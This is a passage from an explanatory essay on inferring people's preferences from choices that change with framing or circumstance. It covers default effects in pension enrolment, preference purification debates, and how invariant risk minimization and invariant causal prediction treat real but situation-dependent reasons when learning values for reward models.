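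Monotonicity matters a great deal. Suppose that 10% of customers defy the default, perhaps because they distrust whatever the company seems to want. Then only 30% always share and 25% never do, so 55% of the consistent customers prefer to share. This figure is 53% when there are no defiers, and it rises as their number grows. But if the number of defiers is unknown, the limits for the whole population widen to 5% and 100%.

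Without monotonicity, a majority can choose an option under each frame even though most people prefer the alternative. If 55% choose an option under one frame and 60% under the other, as few as 15% might prefer it. That would require 40% of people to choose the option only when the frame favors the alternative, which is hard to believe when the frame is a default.

### What default followers want

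Goldin and Reck give two reasons to doubt that the 25% who follow the default have the same preferences as everyone else. First, attention to defaults may be correlated with education, which may also affect how people feel about privacy. Second, people may leave a setting alone because they have little at stake. If those who want privacy care about it intensely and those who would share are mostly indifferent, only the first group will bother to change the setting, and people who want privacy will be overrepresented among the consistent customers.

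This is the same problem as judging a job-training programme by the people who chose to enrol, and Goldin and Reck adapt economists' solutions to it. One is to group people by known characteristics, such as age and income, and work out what the consistent choosers in each group prefer. The researcher then assumes that default followers have the same preferences as the consistent choosers in their group, and averages across the groups, weighted by size. This gives the right answer only if the known characteristics account for any link between following defaults and wanting to share.

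Another solution is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they prefer. A company might simplify the privacy form or give customers more time. Suppose that afterward 45% share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Consistent customers have grown from 75% to 95% of the total, but those who consistently share only from 40% to 45%. So among the 20% of customers who became consistent, only a quarter prefer to share. The limits for the whole population narrow to 45% and 50%.

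This comparison works because the researcher knows that the simpler form is a better setting for finding out what people want, not because it finds what the contexts have in common. The researcher must also be right that neither the simpler form nor the extra time changed anyone's preference.

### Enrolment in a pension plan

Goldin and Reck applied their method to data that Madrian and Shea collected from a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join the firm's pension plan, and 49.1% did. After that, the firm enrolled new employees automatically unless they objected, and 85.9% took part. Under the four assumptions, 49.1% would always enrol and 14.1% would never enrol, so 63.2% would make the same choice under either policy. Of these, 77.7% preferred to enrol.

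The firm did not assign employees to the two policies at random, but people hired before and after the change had similar characteristics, which supports exogeneity. Goldin and Reck also considered whether employees might take the default as advice from their employer, in which case the policy could change their preferences and would be a circumstance. If employees had taken it as advice, those whom the firm had not enrolled automatically might have moved their contributions towards the default rate it had set for the others, but they did not. Calling a feature a frame requires outside evidence of this kind.

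How many of all employees preferred to enrol depends on what else the researcher assumes.

| Assumptions | Default followers who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| The first three only, without monotonicity | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
| All four | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| All four, and default followers are no keener than consistent employees | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| All four, and default followers have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
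| All four, and the two have the same preferences if they share the same pay, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| All four, and within such a group people follow the default only because too little is at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |

There is some evidence that default followers were less keen to enrol. Groups of employees that chose more consistently also tended to have more members who preferred enrolment. For example, the best-paid employees were about 40 percentage points more likely than the worst-paid to choose consistently, and among consistent choosers, the best-paid were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. The three single estimates of the share of the whole workforce that preferred enrolment range from 69.2% to 77.7%, a clear majority, but they depend on assumptions about the people whose choices reveal least.

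Preferences for enrolment were much weaker in groups whose members tended to leave the firm sooner, and the relationship across groups was very close. The firm added 50 cents for each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of pay, but employees kept this money only if they stayed for two years. Goldin and Reck take this relationship as a sign that the preferences reflected sensible expectations about how long employees would stay. A bias towards having money now could also have kept some young and low-paid employees out of the plan under both policies, and the method would not detect this.

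If expectations about leaving explain the result, then by removing the effect of the frame, Goldin and Reck recovered preferences about this plan, at this firm, at this point in an employee's career, rather than anyone's values. Someone who plans to change jobs next year may care about security in old age as much as a colleague who plans to stay. Expected time at the firm is a circumstance, and its effect remains after the researcher removes the effect of the default.

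### Counting only choices that do not conflict

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2007 and 2009. The analyst first lists the "ancillary conditions", the features of a choice that the analyst treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. The analyst then ranks one option above another only if the person's choice between them does not change with those conditions. If it changes, the analyst leaves the options unranked and accepts, in a phrase that Infante and colleagues quote, "whatever ambiguity remains".

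In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who had been given a coffee mug put a median value of $7.12 on it, while students offered a choice between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so it is hard to see why owning the mug for a few minutes should more than double its value. If a single student had both valuations, Bernheim and Rangel's rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8. It would not rank the mug against $5, because the student would keep the mug after receiving it but otherwise take the money. Infante and colleagues point out that we can't tell from the inconsistency whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

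Bernheim and Rangel suggested reducing such gaps by discarding "suspect" choices, which are those made when something impaired the person's attention, understanding or ability to act on a decision. Suppose a worker chooses an apple after lunch and a Mars bar late in the afternoon, both for delivery at the same time next week. An analyst who thinks hunger distorted the afternoon choice can discard it and conclude the worker prefers the apple. This may be reasonable, but the conclusion depends on the analyst's view of hunger as much as on the worker's choices.

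Goldin and Reck raise two practical objections to the rule. Most data sets record each person's choice under only one frame, so the analyst can't see whose choices conflict. The rule also gives no information about the people whose choices depend on the frame, who are the ones a change of default affects. Goldin and Reck make more assumptions, which lets them estimate a population's preferences from single-frame data. But Bernheim and Rangel's rule is better suited to learning about one person, because it ranks options for an individual.

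The two methods also fail differently if the analyst mistakes a circumstance for a frame. Suppose that 40% of people choose ice cream over hot chocolate in winter and 65% do in summer, and an analyst treats the season as irrelevant. With Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the analyst would draw no conclusion about people whose choice changes with the season. With Goldin and Reck's method, the analyst would conclude that between 40% and 65% of people prefer ice cream whatever the season. That would be false, because the share who prefer it changes with the season.

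So in cases where the more ambitious method produces an error, the cautious rule loses information instead. But an analyst who treats many features as irrelevant may find that nearly every choice reverses under one of them, which leaves almost no usable evidence.

### Whether a context-free preference exists

Many behavioural economists have been less willing to leave options unranked. They treat conflicting choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preference the person would have acted on without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the case for "nudging" people towards better decisions, describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. If people always had a single preference under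 these conditions, frames would not threaten premise 2, because they would only hide that preference.

Infante and colleagues object that no such preference need exist. They imagine Joe, who visits a cafeteria and takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently, and would even pay slightly more for it. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and every available fact about the pleasures of cake and the health benefits of fruit. They ask whether his choice would be independent of the display.

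The display would not affect SuperReasoner's choice if the facts, together with what he cares about, determined which dessert is better for him. But suppose some considerations favour cake, others favour fruit, and no way of combining them is uniquely correct. SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, just as Joe does. If he follows that inclination, he makes no error of reasoning, because his reasons did not favour the other dessert. His choices can therefore depend on the display, even though it has nothing to do with his interests.

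Infante and colleagues point out that an arbitrary ranking made by an imaginary person is not evidence of what Joe already prefers. SuperReasoner would have to invent such a ranking for cake and fruit if a fully rational person must have a settled ranking of every pair of options. They conclude that purification depends on an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe in one.

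This argument shows that removing every limitation on a person's thinking could still leave them without a single consistent preference, but it doesn't show how often this would happen. The assumption that reasons run out is convincing when Joe is choosing between cake and fruit, but much less so if he is allergic to the cake. Infante and colleagues accept that some inconsistent choices are mistakes. For example, they think it safe to assume that customers would rather pay less when energy suppliers offer the same product under different tariffs.

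Infante and colleagues also offer a more modest description of what economists are doing. A model of unemployment may need every job seeker to have one home address, although some people have two and some have none. Researchers then assign addresses more or less arbitrarily, without supposing that they have discovered where people truly live. Economists could likewise fill gaps in people's preferences without supposing that they have found people's true preferences, which Infante and colleagues call regularisation. A reward model does something similar. It must give every option a score, so it ranks any two options even when the person has no preference between them.

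Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a preference behind inconsistent choices without assuming an inner agent. In his version of the story, Joe cares about his health and appearance in general and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This is evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than the pleasure of sweets. Hausman also suggested experiments that would present the alternatives without bias.

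Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in 'On the Econ within', answered by adding to Joe's story. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can stick too rigidly to resolutions. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he regrets buying cake. In the cafeteria, he is hungry and weighs these concerns differently. If he had brought too little money for the cake, he would regret having to eat the cheaper fruit. Regret depends on context too, so an analyst who trusts the regret Joe feels at the mirror has already favored his judgment there over his judgment in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which context best represents his true self doesn't help either, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

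They had a similar objection to relying on unbiased experiments. Preference reversals occur between choosing and pricing, though neither is obviously biased, so a researcher who wants an unbiased experiment still has to decide which to trust.

The rejoinder refutes the claim that regret automatically identifies a person's true preference, but it does not show that Hausman's Joe is impossible. Infante and colleagues stipulate that their Joe's regrets vary with context, and real people may or may not be like him. Someone who regrets the cake in front of the mirror, at the next meal and on holiday, and who avoids the cafeteria because of it, gives much better evidence of a settled preference than someone who regrets it only in front of the mirror. Researchers can compare what people think of their choices across contexts, just as they compare the choices themselves. They will find a stable judgement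 for some people and some decisions, but not necessarily for all.

### Coherence without an inner agent

A later defence of purification relies on structural rationality instead of an inner agent. A person is structurally rational when their attitudes fit together, however they arrived at them. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, and believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake and that the choice is up to him. If he does not intend to choose the fruit, his attitudes do not fit together.

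On this account, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if his attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. They don't have to exist already in his mind, just as a teacher can correct a pupil's sum without assuming that the pupil had the right answer in mind. Thoma also finds it more plausible to think of purified preferences as ones people should have than as ones they already have.

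This answers the charge that purification relies on bad psychology, but there is often more than one way to make a person's attitudes coherent. Joe could start intending to choose fruit or stop intending to stay healthy, and each is a single change. A defender can choose between them by appealing to the general fact that health is good for people. That may be sensible advice, but part of the answer then comes from a view about what is good for people in general rather than from Joe's own attitudes.

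Thoma argues that this problem is widespread. Even if a rational person must have precise preferences, it does not follow that there is one particular set they ought to have. She calls this mistaken inference the precision fallacy.

Her main example is someone choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tastefully fitted, with a short commute, but far from nature. The other is large and close to nature, but has tacky fittings and a long commute. The person picks the small flat after an annoying journey to work, and the large one when the estate agent's office has beautiful pictures of nature on the wall. The person agrees that neither the journey nor the pictures should matter. Someone who keeps switching could end up paying the estate agent a fee for every change, which is a good argument for settling on one flat. But this argument does not favour either flat, and the person's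 desires may not either.

The Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, has the same structure. In the version that Infante and colleagues discuss, a person first chooses between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 in the second.

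Each gamble is equivalent to a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each choice, 89 of the tickets pay the same amount whichever option the person takes, and the two choices are identical for the other 11. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the 89 tickets should therefore make no difference. The person can become consistent by taking the larger risk both times or the smaller risk both times. The statistician Leonard Savage, who at first chose like most people, decided to change his second choice. Thoma thinks that often no psychological fact about a person determines which change would better reflect their attitude to risk.

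Thoma's argument applies when people's desires are vague or when nothing settles how to weigh them against each other. She allows that some inconsistent choices have other causes, including mistakes. She does not direct her argument at Bernheim and Rangel, whose rule leaves options unranked when choices conflict. According to an LSE blog post that draws on the same idea, inconsistent choices may be slightly different trade-offs that are all permissible, so an analyst needs specific grounds, such as a false belief, for calling one of them a mistake.

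### The impossibility argument

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, subtitled "an impossibility result", gives a more formal argument about what an analyst must assume to infer a person's welfare from their choices. It distinguishes four axioms. In the paper, "context" means only features that affect choices but that the analyst considers irrelevant to the person's welfare, so a context here is a frame.

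- **Normative individualism:** judgements about what is better for a person must rest on that person's choices. One option can be better than another only if the person would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if they would choose it in every context.
- **Behavioural context-independence:** the person makes the same choices in every context.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for the person is the same in every context.
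- **Consumer sovereignty:** in each context, the option the person chooses there is the better one.

If someone makes the same choices in every context, normative individualism implies the last two axioms, because whatever the person always chooses is always better for them. Traditional economics could therefore accept all four axioms.

Consumer sovereignty and normative context-independence conflict when a person's choices change with the context. Suppose a customer shares her data under an opt-out policy but refuses under an opt-in policy. Consumer sovereignty implies that sharing is better for her under opt-out and worse under opt-in, while normative context-independence implies that it is better under both or worse under both. Normative individualism doesn't settle which option is better, because she would choose each in some context. The analyst has to choose an axiom, and an analyst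 who chooses normative context-independence still has to find out which option the customer prefers.

Purification requires the axiom of normative context-independence. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, its justification is limited when behaviour depends on context, which suggests there might be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices. This conclusion is more tentative than the paper's subtitle suggests. In *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) draw the related lesson that theorists must be explicit about the values they rely on when they characterise a person's welfare.

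The two axioms do conflict logically, but this shows only that purification fails as a general method that would work on any inconsistent choices without further evidence. Goldin and Reck's frame separability is in effect normative context-independence for a single feature that the researcher has examined. They could support it for the pension default with evidence about how employees behaved. Supporting it for every feature that might differ between two batches of preference data would be much harder.

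Premise 2 therefore needs a restriction. A learner can safely discard a feature's effect if there is independent evidence that the feature is a frame. If the person also has a settled preference behind the conflicting choices, the learner may be able to recover it. Otherwise, as with SuperReasoner's desserts, the learner should leave the options unranked or state that it ranked them only for convenience.

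If the feature is a circumstance, discarding its effect can remove part of the value. The patient who wants a long talk before planned surgery wants instant action in an emergency, and a learner that kept only what the two cases have in common would lose how good care depends on urgency. To avoid this, someone has to decide that urgency matters before the search for invariant relations begins, because the patient's choices would look the same if urgency were only a frame.

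## Invariant prediction and what it removes

There are two main methods of searching for invariant relations. Invariant causal prediction tests sets of features for invariance and reports only the features that appear in every set that passes. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains a model under the constraint that the same predictor must be the best one in every environment. Researchers designed both methods to find causes and remove spurious features. Whether the results are informative about values depends on how the methods treat a preference that is real but changes with circumstances.

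Suppose a patient values honesty in doctors. For each doctor, a learner has three numbers, all relative to the average doctor. Candour is how honest the doctor is, and so how well this option serves the value. Strength of preference is how much the patient wants this doctor. Praise is how warmly the patient writes about the doctor afterwards. They are related as follows:

strength of preference = candour + noise

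praise = strength of preference + noise with variance 1

Praise predicts the preference well, but it is a spurious feature because it is an effect of the preference and so can't be a reason for it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM with an example that has this structure.

### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the principle that the way an outcome depends on all its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change. In the linear version, the outcome is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error, and both the weights and the whole distribution of the error must be the same in every environment.

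Invariant causal prediction uses this property in reverse:

1. List every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. For each set, predict the outcome by regression, which finds the weights with the smallest average squared error. Reject the set if the weights or the distribution of the errors differ between environments.
3. Report the features that appear in every set that passed.

Suppose the patient chooses first in a small town and later in a city, where doctors differ more in candour. The variance of candour is 1 in the town and 4 in the city, and the noise in the patient's preference has variance 1 in both. Candour alone passes because regression on it gives a weight of 1 and an error variance of 1 in both places. Candour and praise together also pass, with weights of 0.5 each and an error variance of 0.5 in both places. Praise alone fails because its weight is 0.67 in the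 town and 0.83 in the city. The empty set fails because preferences vary more in the city. Candour is the only feature in both passing sets, so the method correctly selects it.

The last step makes the method cautious. If the test wrongly rejects the true set of causes at most 5% of the time, the true set passes at least 95% of the time. When it does, every feature common to all the passing sets is a cause. Peters and colleagues therefore guarantee that, with at least 95% probability, every feature the method reports is a cause, but not that it finds every cause. With data from only one environment, the empty set passes and the method reports nothing.

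The researcher doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, but the difference must not act directly on the outcome. The number of possible sets of features is also a practical limit, since twenty features give more than a million sets.

### When the noise changes too

Now suppose the patient's preferences are also noisier in the city, perhaps because it is harder to learn about the doctors there. Let candour and the noise in the preference each have variance *v*, with *v* = 1 in the town and *v* = 4 in the city.

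| Features used | Weights in the town | Weights in the city | Error variance in the town | Error variance in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 8 |
| Candour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Praise | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Candour and praise | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Candour still has a weight of 1 in both places, but the error variance is four times as large in the city. Invariant causal prediction requires the whole distribution of errors to match, so it rejects candour along with the other three sets and identifies no stable predictor. This is a useful warning that the method's assumption is wrong, but the method has failed to find the patient's value, which has not changed.

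Arjovsky and colleagues respond by requiring only that the average outcome, given the features, be the same in every environment. Noise levels vary in many real problems, but candour still meets this requirement because the variation doesn't change the best prediction, which is that preference equals candour. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* that the usual assumption for causes can be relaxed in the same way.

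Ordinary training doesn't single out candour either. If a developer pools equal amounts of data from the town and the city, regression gives candour a weight of 0.29 and praise 0.71. This predicts the training data well, with an error variance of 0.59 in the town and 0.84 in the city, compared with 1 and 4 for candour alone. But the patient might later start writing polite reviews of everyone, raising the variance of the noise in praise from 1 to 100. With *v* = 1, the pooled predictor's error variance would then be about 51, while that of candour alone would still be 1.

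Changing the proportions of town and city data doesn't solve the problem, because the weight on praise will still be between 0.5 and 0.8. Minimizing the worst-case error across environments doesn't solve it either, since Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to weighting the environments differently.

### The two levels of invariant risk minimization

IRM splits a model into two parts. The representation, Φ, turns the raw data into features. The predictor, *w*, turns those features into a prediction. If *R*ₑ is the average error in environment *e*, the objective is:

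minimise the sum over all *e* of *R*ₑ(*w* applied to Φ)

subject to: in every *e*, no other predictor applied to Φ has a smaller *R*ₑ than *w*

The constraint is the inner level. A representation satisfies it if a single predictor is best in every environment, which we check by finding the best predictor for each environment separately. At the outer level, we choose the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. In the example with changing noise, a representation that contains only candour satisfies it. So does one that discards everything, because the best prediction is then the average preference, which is zero in both environments. We choose the candour representation because its error variances add up to 5, while the other's add up to 10.

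IRM searches for a representation rather than a subset of the recorded features, because those features may be mixtures of the relevant ones. For example, a reward model receives the text of an answer, and no single word in it measures honesty. Suppose the data contain only two scores, candour plus praise and candour minus praise. Lu and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction fails in cases like this, since each score contains some praise and so no set of scores isolates candour. A learned representation can still recover candour by computing half the sum of the two scores.

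### IRMv1 and its penalty

The two-level problem is hard to solve because checking each candidate representation requires solving a separate training problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive a practical version, IRMv1.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty, so that a model may violate it to some degree. An obvious penalty is the distance between the shared predictor and the best predictor for each environment, but this gives no useful guidance to a training algorithm that works by small steps, because the distance grows as the model approaches the right answer and then suddenly drops to zero. Suppose the representation shrinks praise to a hundredth of its size. Regression in the town then gives it a weight of 50 instead of 0.5, and the distance becomes enormous. If the representation removes praise entirely, the distance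 is zero.

The better penalty measures how much a small change to the shared predictor would reduce the error in each environment. If the predictor is already the best one for an environment, no small change will reduce the error there.

One more problem remains. Halving every feature and doubling every weight leaves the predictions the same, and a model could use this freedom to shrink the penalty without becoming any more invariant. The solution is to let Φ make the whole prediction and fix *w* as the number 1. IRMv1 then minimises:

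sum over all *e* of [ *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ(*w* × Φ) at *w* = 1)² ]

The slope is how fast the error in an environment would change if we multiplied all the predictions by slightly more than 1. A positive slope means the predictions are too large for that environment, and a negative slope means they are too small. The developer chooses the number λ, which determines how much invariance matters relative to accuracy.

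For the pooled predictor above, the slope is 0.61 in the town and −0.61 in the city. The best multiplier for its predictions is 0.85 in the town and 1.05 in the city. No single multiplier is best in both, so the penalty is 0.75λ. For a predictor that uses candour alone, the best multiplier is 1 in both places and the penalty is zero.

We can also check that nothing else does as well. If the prediction is *a* × candour + *b* × praise, the slope is:

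2 × { *v* × [ (*a* + *b*)² + *b*² − *a* − 2*b* ] + *b*² }

This is zero for both *v* = 1 and *v* = 4 only if the square bracket and *b*² are both zero. So *b* must be 0, and *a* must be 0 or 1. Setting *a* = 0 predicts nothing, while *a* = 1 predicts from candour alone and has the smaller error. IRMv1 is ordinary training when λ = 0, and it therefore approaches the right answer as λ grows.

For linear models, a penalty on one multiplier can be enough to enforce invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the loss has zero slope with respect to that multiplier in every environment exactly when some representation exists on which the same predictor is best in all of them.

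### Where the two methods disagree

The first pair of contexts, in which only the range of doctors differed, gives the opposite result. Candour alone and candour with praise were both invariant there, and invariant causal prediction kept only candour, which they had in common. IRM instead picks candour with praise because it is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.5 instead of 1. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) observe in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* that when the number of environments is limited, predictors other than the causal one may also be invariant. Later theorems on when IRM fails, including those in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), show that the problem is not confined to small examples.

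IRM tolerates noise in the example because the data record the strength of each preference. Most preference data record only which option the person chose, and extra noise moves those choices closer to an even split, as in the earlier example of the tired patient. If one context is noisier than another, the average choice, given the doctors' features, differs between the two contexts, and IRM will reject candour as invariant causal prediction did. A developer who applies IRM to recorded choices needs to model differences in noise separately.

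### Experiments with known shortcuts

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as below five or not, but they made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a model that relied perfectly on shape would score 75%. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour therefore predicted the training labels better than shape did. In the test environment, it matched only 10% of the time. A model trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test. The IRM model scored 70.8% and 66.9%, and its test score was close to the 73% achieved by a model given no colour information.

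In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on text. In one task, which resembles preference learning, the model had to predict from a book review whether readers had voted it helpful. They inserted words that matched the label in 70% of reviews in one environment, 90% in the other, and none of the test reviews. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 11.7% with ordinary training, but only from 75.8% to 67.2% with IRM. Across three tasks and three ways of creating a shortcut, IRM always did better than ordinary training once the shortcut reversed, by 7 to 58 percentage points, and always did worse while the shortcut still worked, by 2 to 12 points.

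The gains are large, but the researchers knew which feature was spurious and built environments in which its strength varied. They also trained only the last layer of the language model. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies that used naturally occurring differences, such as genres of text, found little or no advantage over ordinary training.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem with values. They inserted the name Morgan Freeman into some positive film reviews and Adam Sandler into some negative ones, and made the pairing less reliable in one environment than in the other. With a strong penalty, IRM raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% when the names were paired with the opposite sentiment. On the original reviews, without inserted names, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. An inserted name is spurious, but real viewers may well like a film because of who is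 in it. If the cast mattered more to viewers in one environment than in another, the training data would contain the same kind of variation, and IRM would suppress the cast's influence too.

### A reason whose weight changes

Suppose the patient also cares how long a doctor spends talking, and wants a long talk before planned surgery but a short one in an emergency:

before planned surgery: strength of preference = candour + 1 × length + noise

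in an emergency: strength of preference = candour − 0.5 × length + noise

Length is measured relative to the average doctor and is unrelated to candour. The two features and the noise each have variance 1. Unlike praise, length is a cause of the choice, and the patient could explain why it matters.

IRM removes it anyway. If the prediction is *a* × candour + *b* × length, the penalty is zero only if *a*² − *a* + *b*² − *b* = 0 before surgery and *a*² − *a* + *b*² + *b*/2 = 0 in an emergency. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1.5*b* = 0, so the weight on length must be zero, which leaves candour with a weight of 1.

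This makes the predictions worse in both situations. The error variance is 2 before surgery and 1.25 in an emergency, but it could have been 1 in both. It also leads to bad recommendations. Suppose one doctor is one unit more candid than another, who talks for two units longer. Before surgery, the patient prefers the talkative doctor by 1. In an emergency, the patient prefers the candid one by 2. IRM predicts a preference of 1 for the candid doctor in both cases, so it recommends the wrong doctor before surgery.

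Pooled training does no better at describing this patient. It gives length a weight of 0.25, the average of 1 and −0.5, which is wrong in both situations. But its average error is slightly smaller than IRM's (1.56 versus 1.63), because there is no spurious feature here for IRM to remove.

Both methods assume this case does not occur. Peters and colleagues do not allow a change of environment to affect the outcome directly, and Arjovsky and colleagues count an environment as valid only if the average outcome, given its causes, stays the same. An emergency that changes how much the patient cares about long consultations violates both conditions, so neither method guarantees anything about situational preferences. IRM removes them only because their weights vary, as the weight on praise does.

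Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, study almost the same example. The outcome has one cause with a constant weight, one cause whose weight is 1 in some environments and −1 in others, and one effect. IRM keeps only the first cause. They call the second cause "non-invariant but informative" and object that IRM discards it along with the effect. They suggest grouping environments by the second cause's weight and applying IRM within each group, which keeps both causes and still removes the effect.

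They tried this on house prices, which partly reflect what buyers want. They trained models on houses built from 1910 to 1970 and tested them on houses built from 1970 to 2010, with prices scaled to have a variance of 1.

| Method | Training houses | Average squared error | Squared error in the worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
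| Ordinary training | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

IRM did worst when it had to find what was common to all six decades, as we would expect if it had discarded features that mattered more in some decades than in others. Leaving out the oldest houses reduced IRM's average error by 0.095 and that of ordinary training by 0.044. When both methods used only the later houses, their average errors were almost the same, and IRM had a clear advantage only in the worst decade.

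Grouping also requires knowledge from outside the data. Choraria and colleagues assumed that houses built closer together in time would be more alike. Without such an assumption, they note, the work needed to find the right group grows exponentially with the number of environments.

### Recording the circumstance

Another way to keep consultation length is to record what changes its weight. Suppose two hospitals record the choices of patients like this one. In the first, 80% of choices come before planned surgery and 20% in emergencies, while in the second the split is 40% and 60%. If the data doesn't mark which choices were made in emergencies, a learner finds a different average weight in each hospital, and IRM removes length. With emergencies marked, the learner finds the same pattern in both hospitals.

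| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on length, urgency not recorded | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Weight on length before planned surgery | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on length in emergencies | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When urgency is included as an input, the relation is invariant and length stays in the model. Only a column of data has been added, and the patients are the same.

Both hospitals need to handle both planned surgery and emergencies. Arjovsky and colleagues require the average outcome to match only for feature values that occur in every environment. If one hospital handled only planned surgery and the other only emergencies, no case in one would have the same feature values as a case in the other, so any relation would count as invariant.

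Recording more circumstances can also bring back spurious features. The weight on praise changed between the town and the city because *v* changed. If the data include *v*, a single formula, with a weight of 1/(*v* + 1) on candour and *v*/(*v* + 1) on praise, is correct in both places, and IRM will keep the praise. To exclude it, someone has to know that the patient wrote the reviews after forming the preference, which doesn't follow from the invariance of any relation.

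IRM separates relations that are stable given the recorded inputs from relations that depend on something the inputs leave out. This is different from separating reasons from spurious features.

| | Weight is the same in every context | Weight changes between contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the choice | Candour: IRM keeps it | Length, with urgency unrecorded: IRM removes it |
| Not a reason for the choice | Praise, when only the range of doctors differs: IRM keeps it | Praise, when the noise differs: IRM removes it |

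IRM also does not separate values from situational preferences. The patient's wish for a long talk before surgery may be a passing preference that ends after the operation, or it may reflect a lasting concern for good care, expressed this way when there is time to talk. In either case, IRM removes length if urgency is missing from the data and keeps it if urgency is included. When a feature disappears, the engineer learns that its weight depends on something unrecorded, but has to find out what that is to tell whether the patient's values are involved.

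### Invariance as a mark of truth

Some philosophers have argued that invariance is more than a useful test. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, brings their arguments together in *Against All Likelihood* and argues that we should judge a statement's truth by whether it holds up across relevant changes of circumstance, not by how probable it is in one body of data. If a language model's training text repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model would assign the claim a high probability. We would still reject it, because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias would contradict it.

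The argument relies heavily on Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it is invariant under all "admissible transformations", such as a change of observer or of measuring method. In special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about an object's length but agree about the space-time interval, which combines distance and time. On Nozick's view, only the interval is objective. Lopez-Paz also cites James Woodward, for whom a relation is causal if it stays the same under at least some interventions. On this view, invariant relations are useful because we can rely on them when we change something.

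If the argument is right, it gives some support to looking for invariance in people's choices. A claim about what a patient values is more credible if it explains choices in a hospital, in a town and in a questionnaire than if it explains only one of these. But the invariant can be a rule that takes the situation into account, rather than a constant weight on each feature. For example, a stone weighs about six times as much on Earth as on the Moon. If the data recorded only the stone's mass, the relation between mass and weight would vary, and IRM would discard mass. If the data also included the strength of gravity in each place, one law would cover both. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly write that different phenomena can obey the same laws "once described with the correct variables". In the same way, a patient may want long consultations before surgery and short ones in emergencies, and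 this can be an objective fact about them, the same for every observer, even though the preference changes with the situation.

The philosophical argument doesn't identify the correct variables. Nozick thought that scientists discover the admissible transformations and the objective facts together, by adjusting their view of each in light of the other. In physics, experiments can force such adjustments. With values, people may disagree partly about which circumstances ought to matter to a person, and further observations of the same choices won't resolve that.

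Lopez-Paz concedes that evidence for IRM as an improvement on ordinary training has been limited. He proposes asking a language model the same question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers share, but exempts normative questions, "where no single objective core exists". For those, he points to a method that preserves the differences between people's perspectives. His proposal could still apply to what a particular patient values, because that is a question of fact, not of what people ought to do. Lopez-Paz also warns that varying the context exposes errors that come from one way of framing a question, but not errors that run through all of a model's training data. Similarly, if a patient always mistook a confident manner for honesty, the mistake would look equally stable in the town, in the city and in both hospitals.

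## What choices in several contexts can identify

No method of comparing contexts, including invariant risk minimization, can recover more than the data determine. Premise 3 is that the recorded contexts differ in the right ways, and premise 4 is that a learner can find the part that does not vary. Both can fail if two different accounts of what a person cares about fit every choice in every context. Researchers have worked out exactly when this happens for records of behaviour over time. For comparisons between pairs of options, which most reward models learn from, they have found fewer guarantees and several ways the inference can fail.

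### Why one environment leaves the reward open

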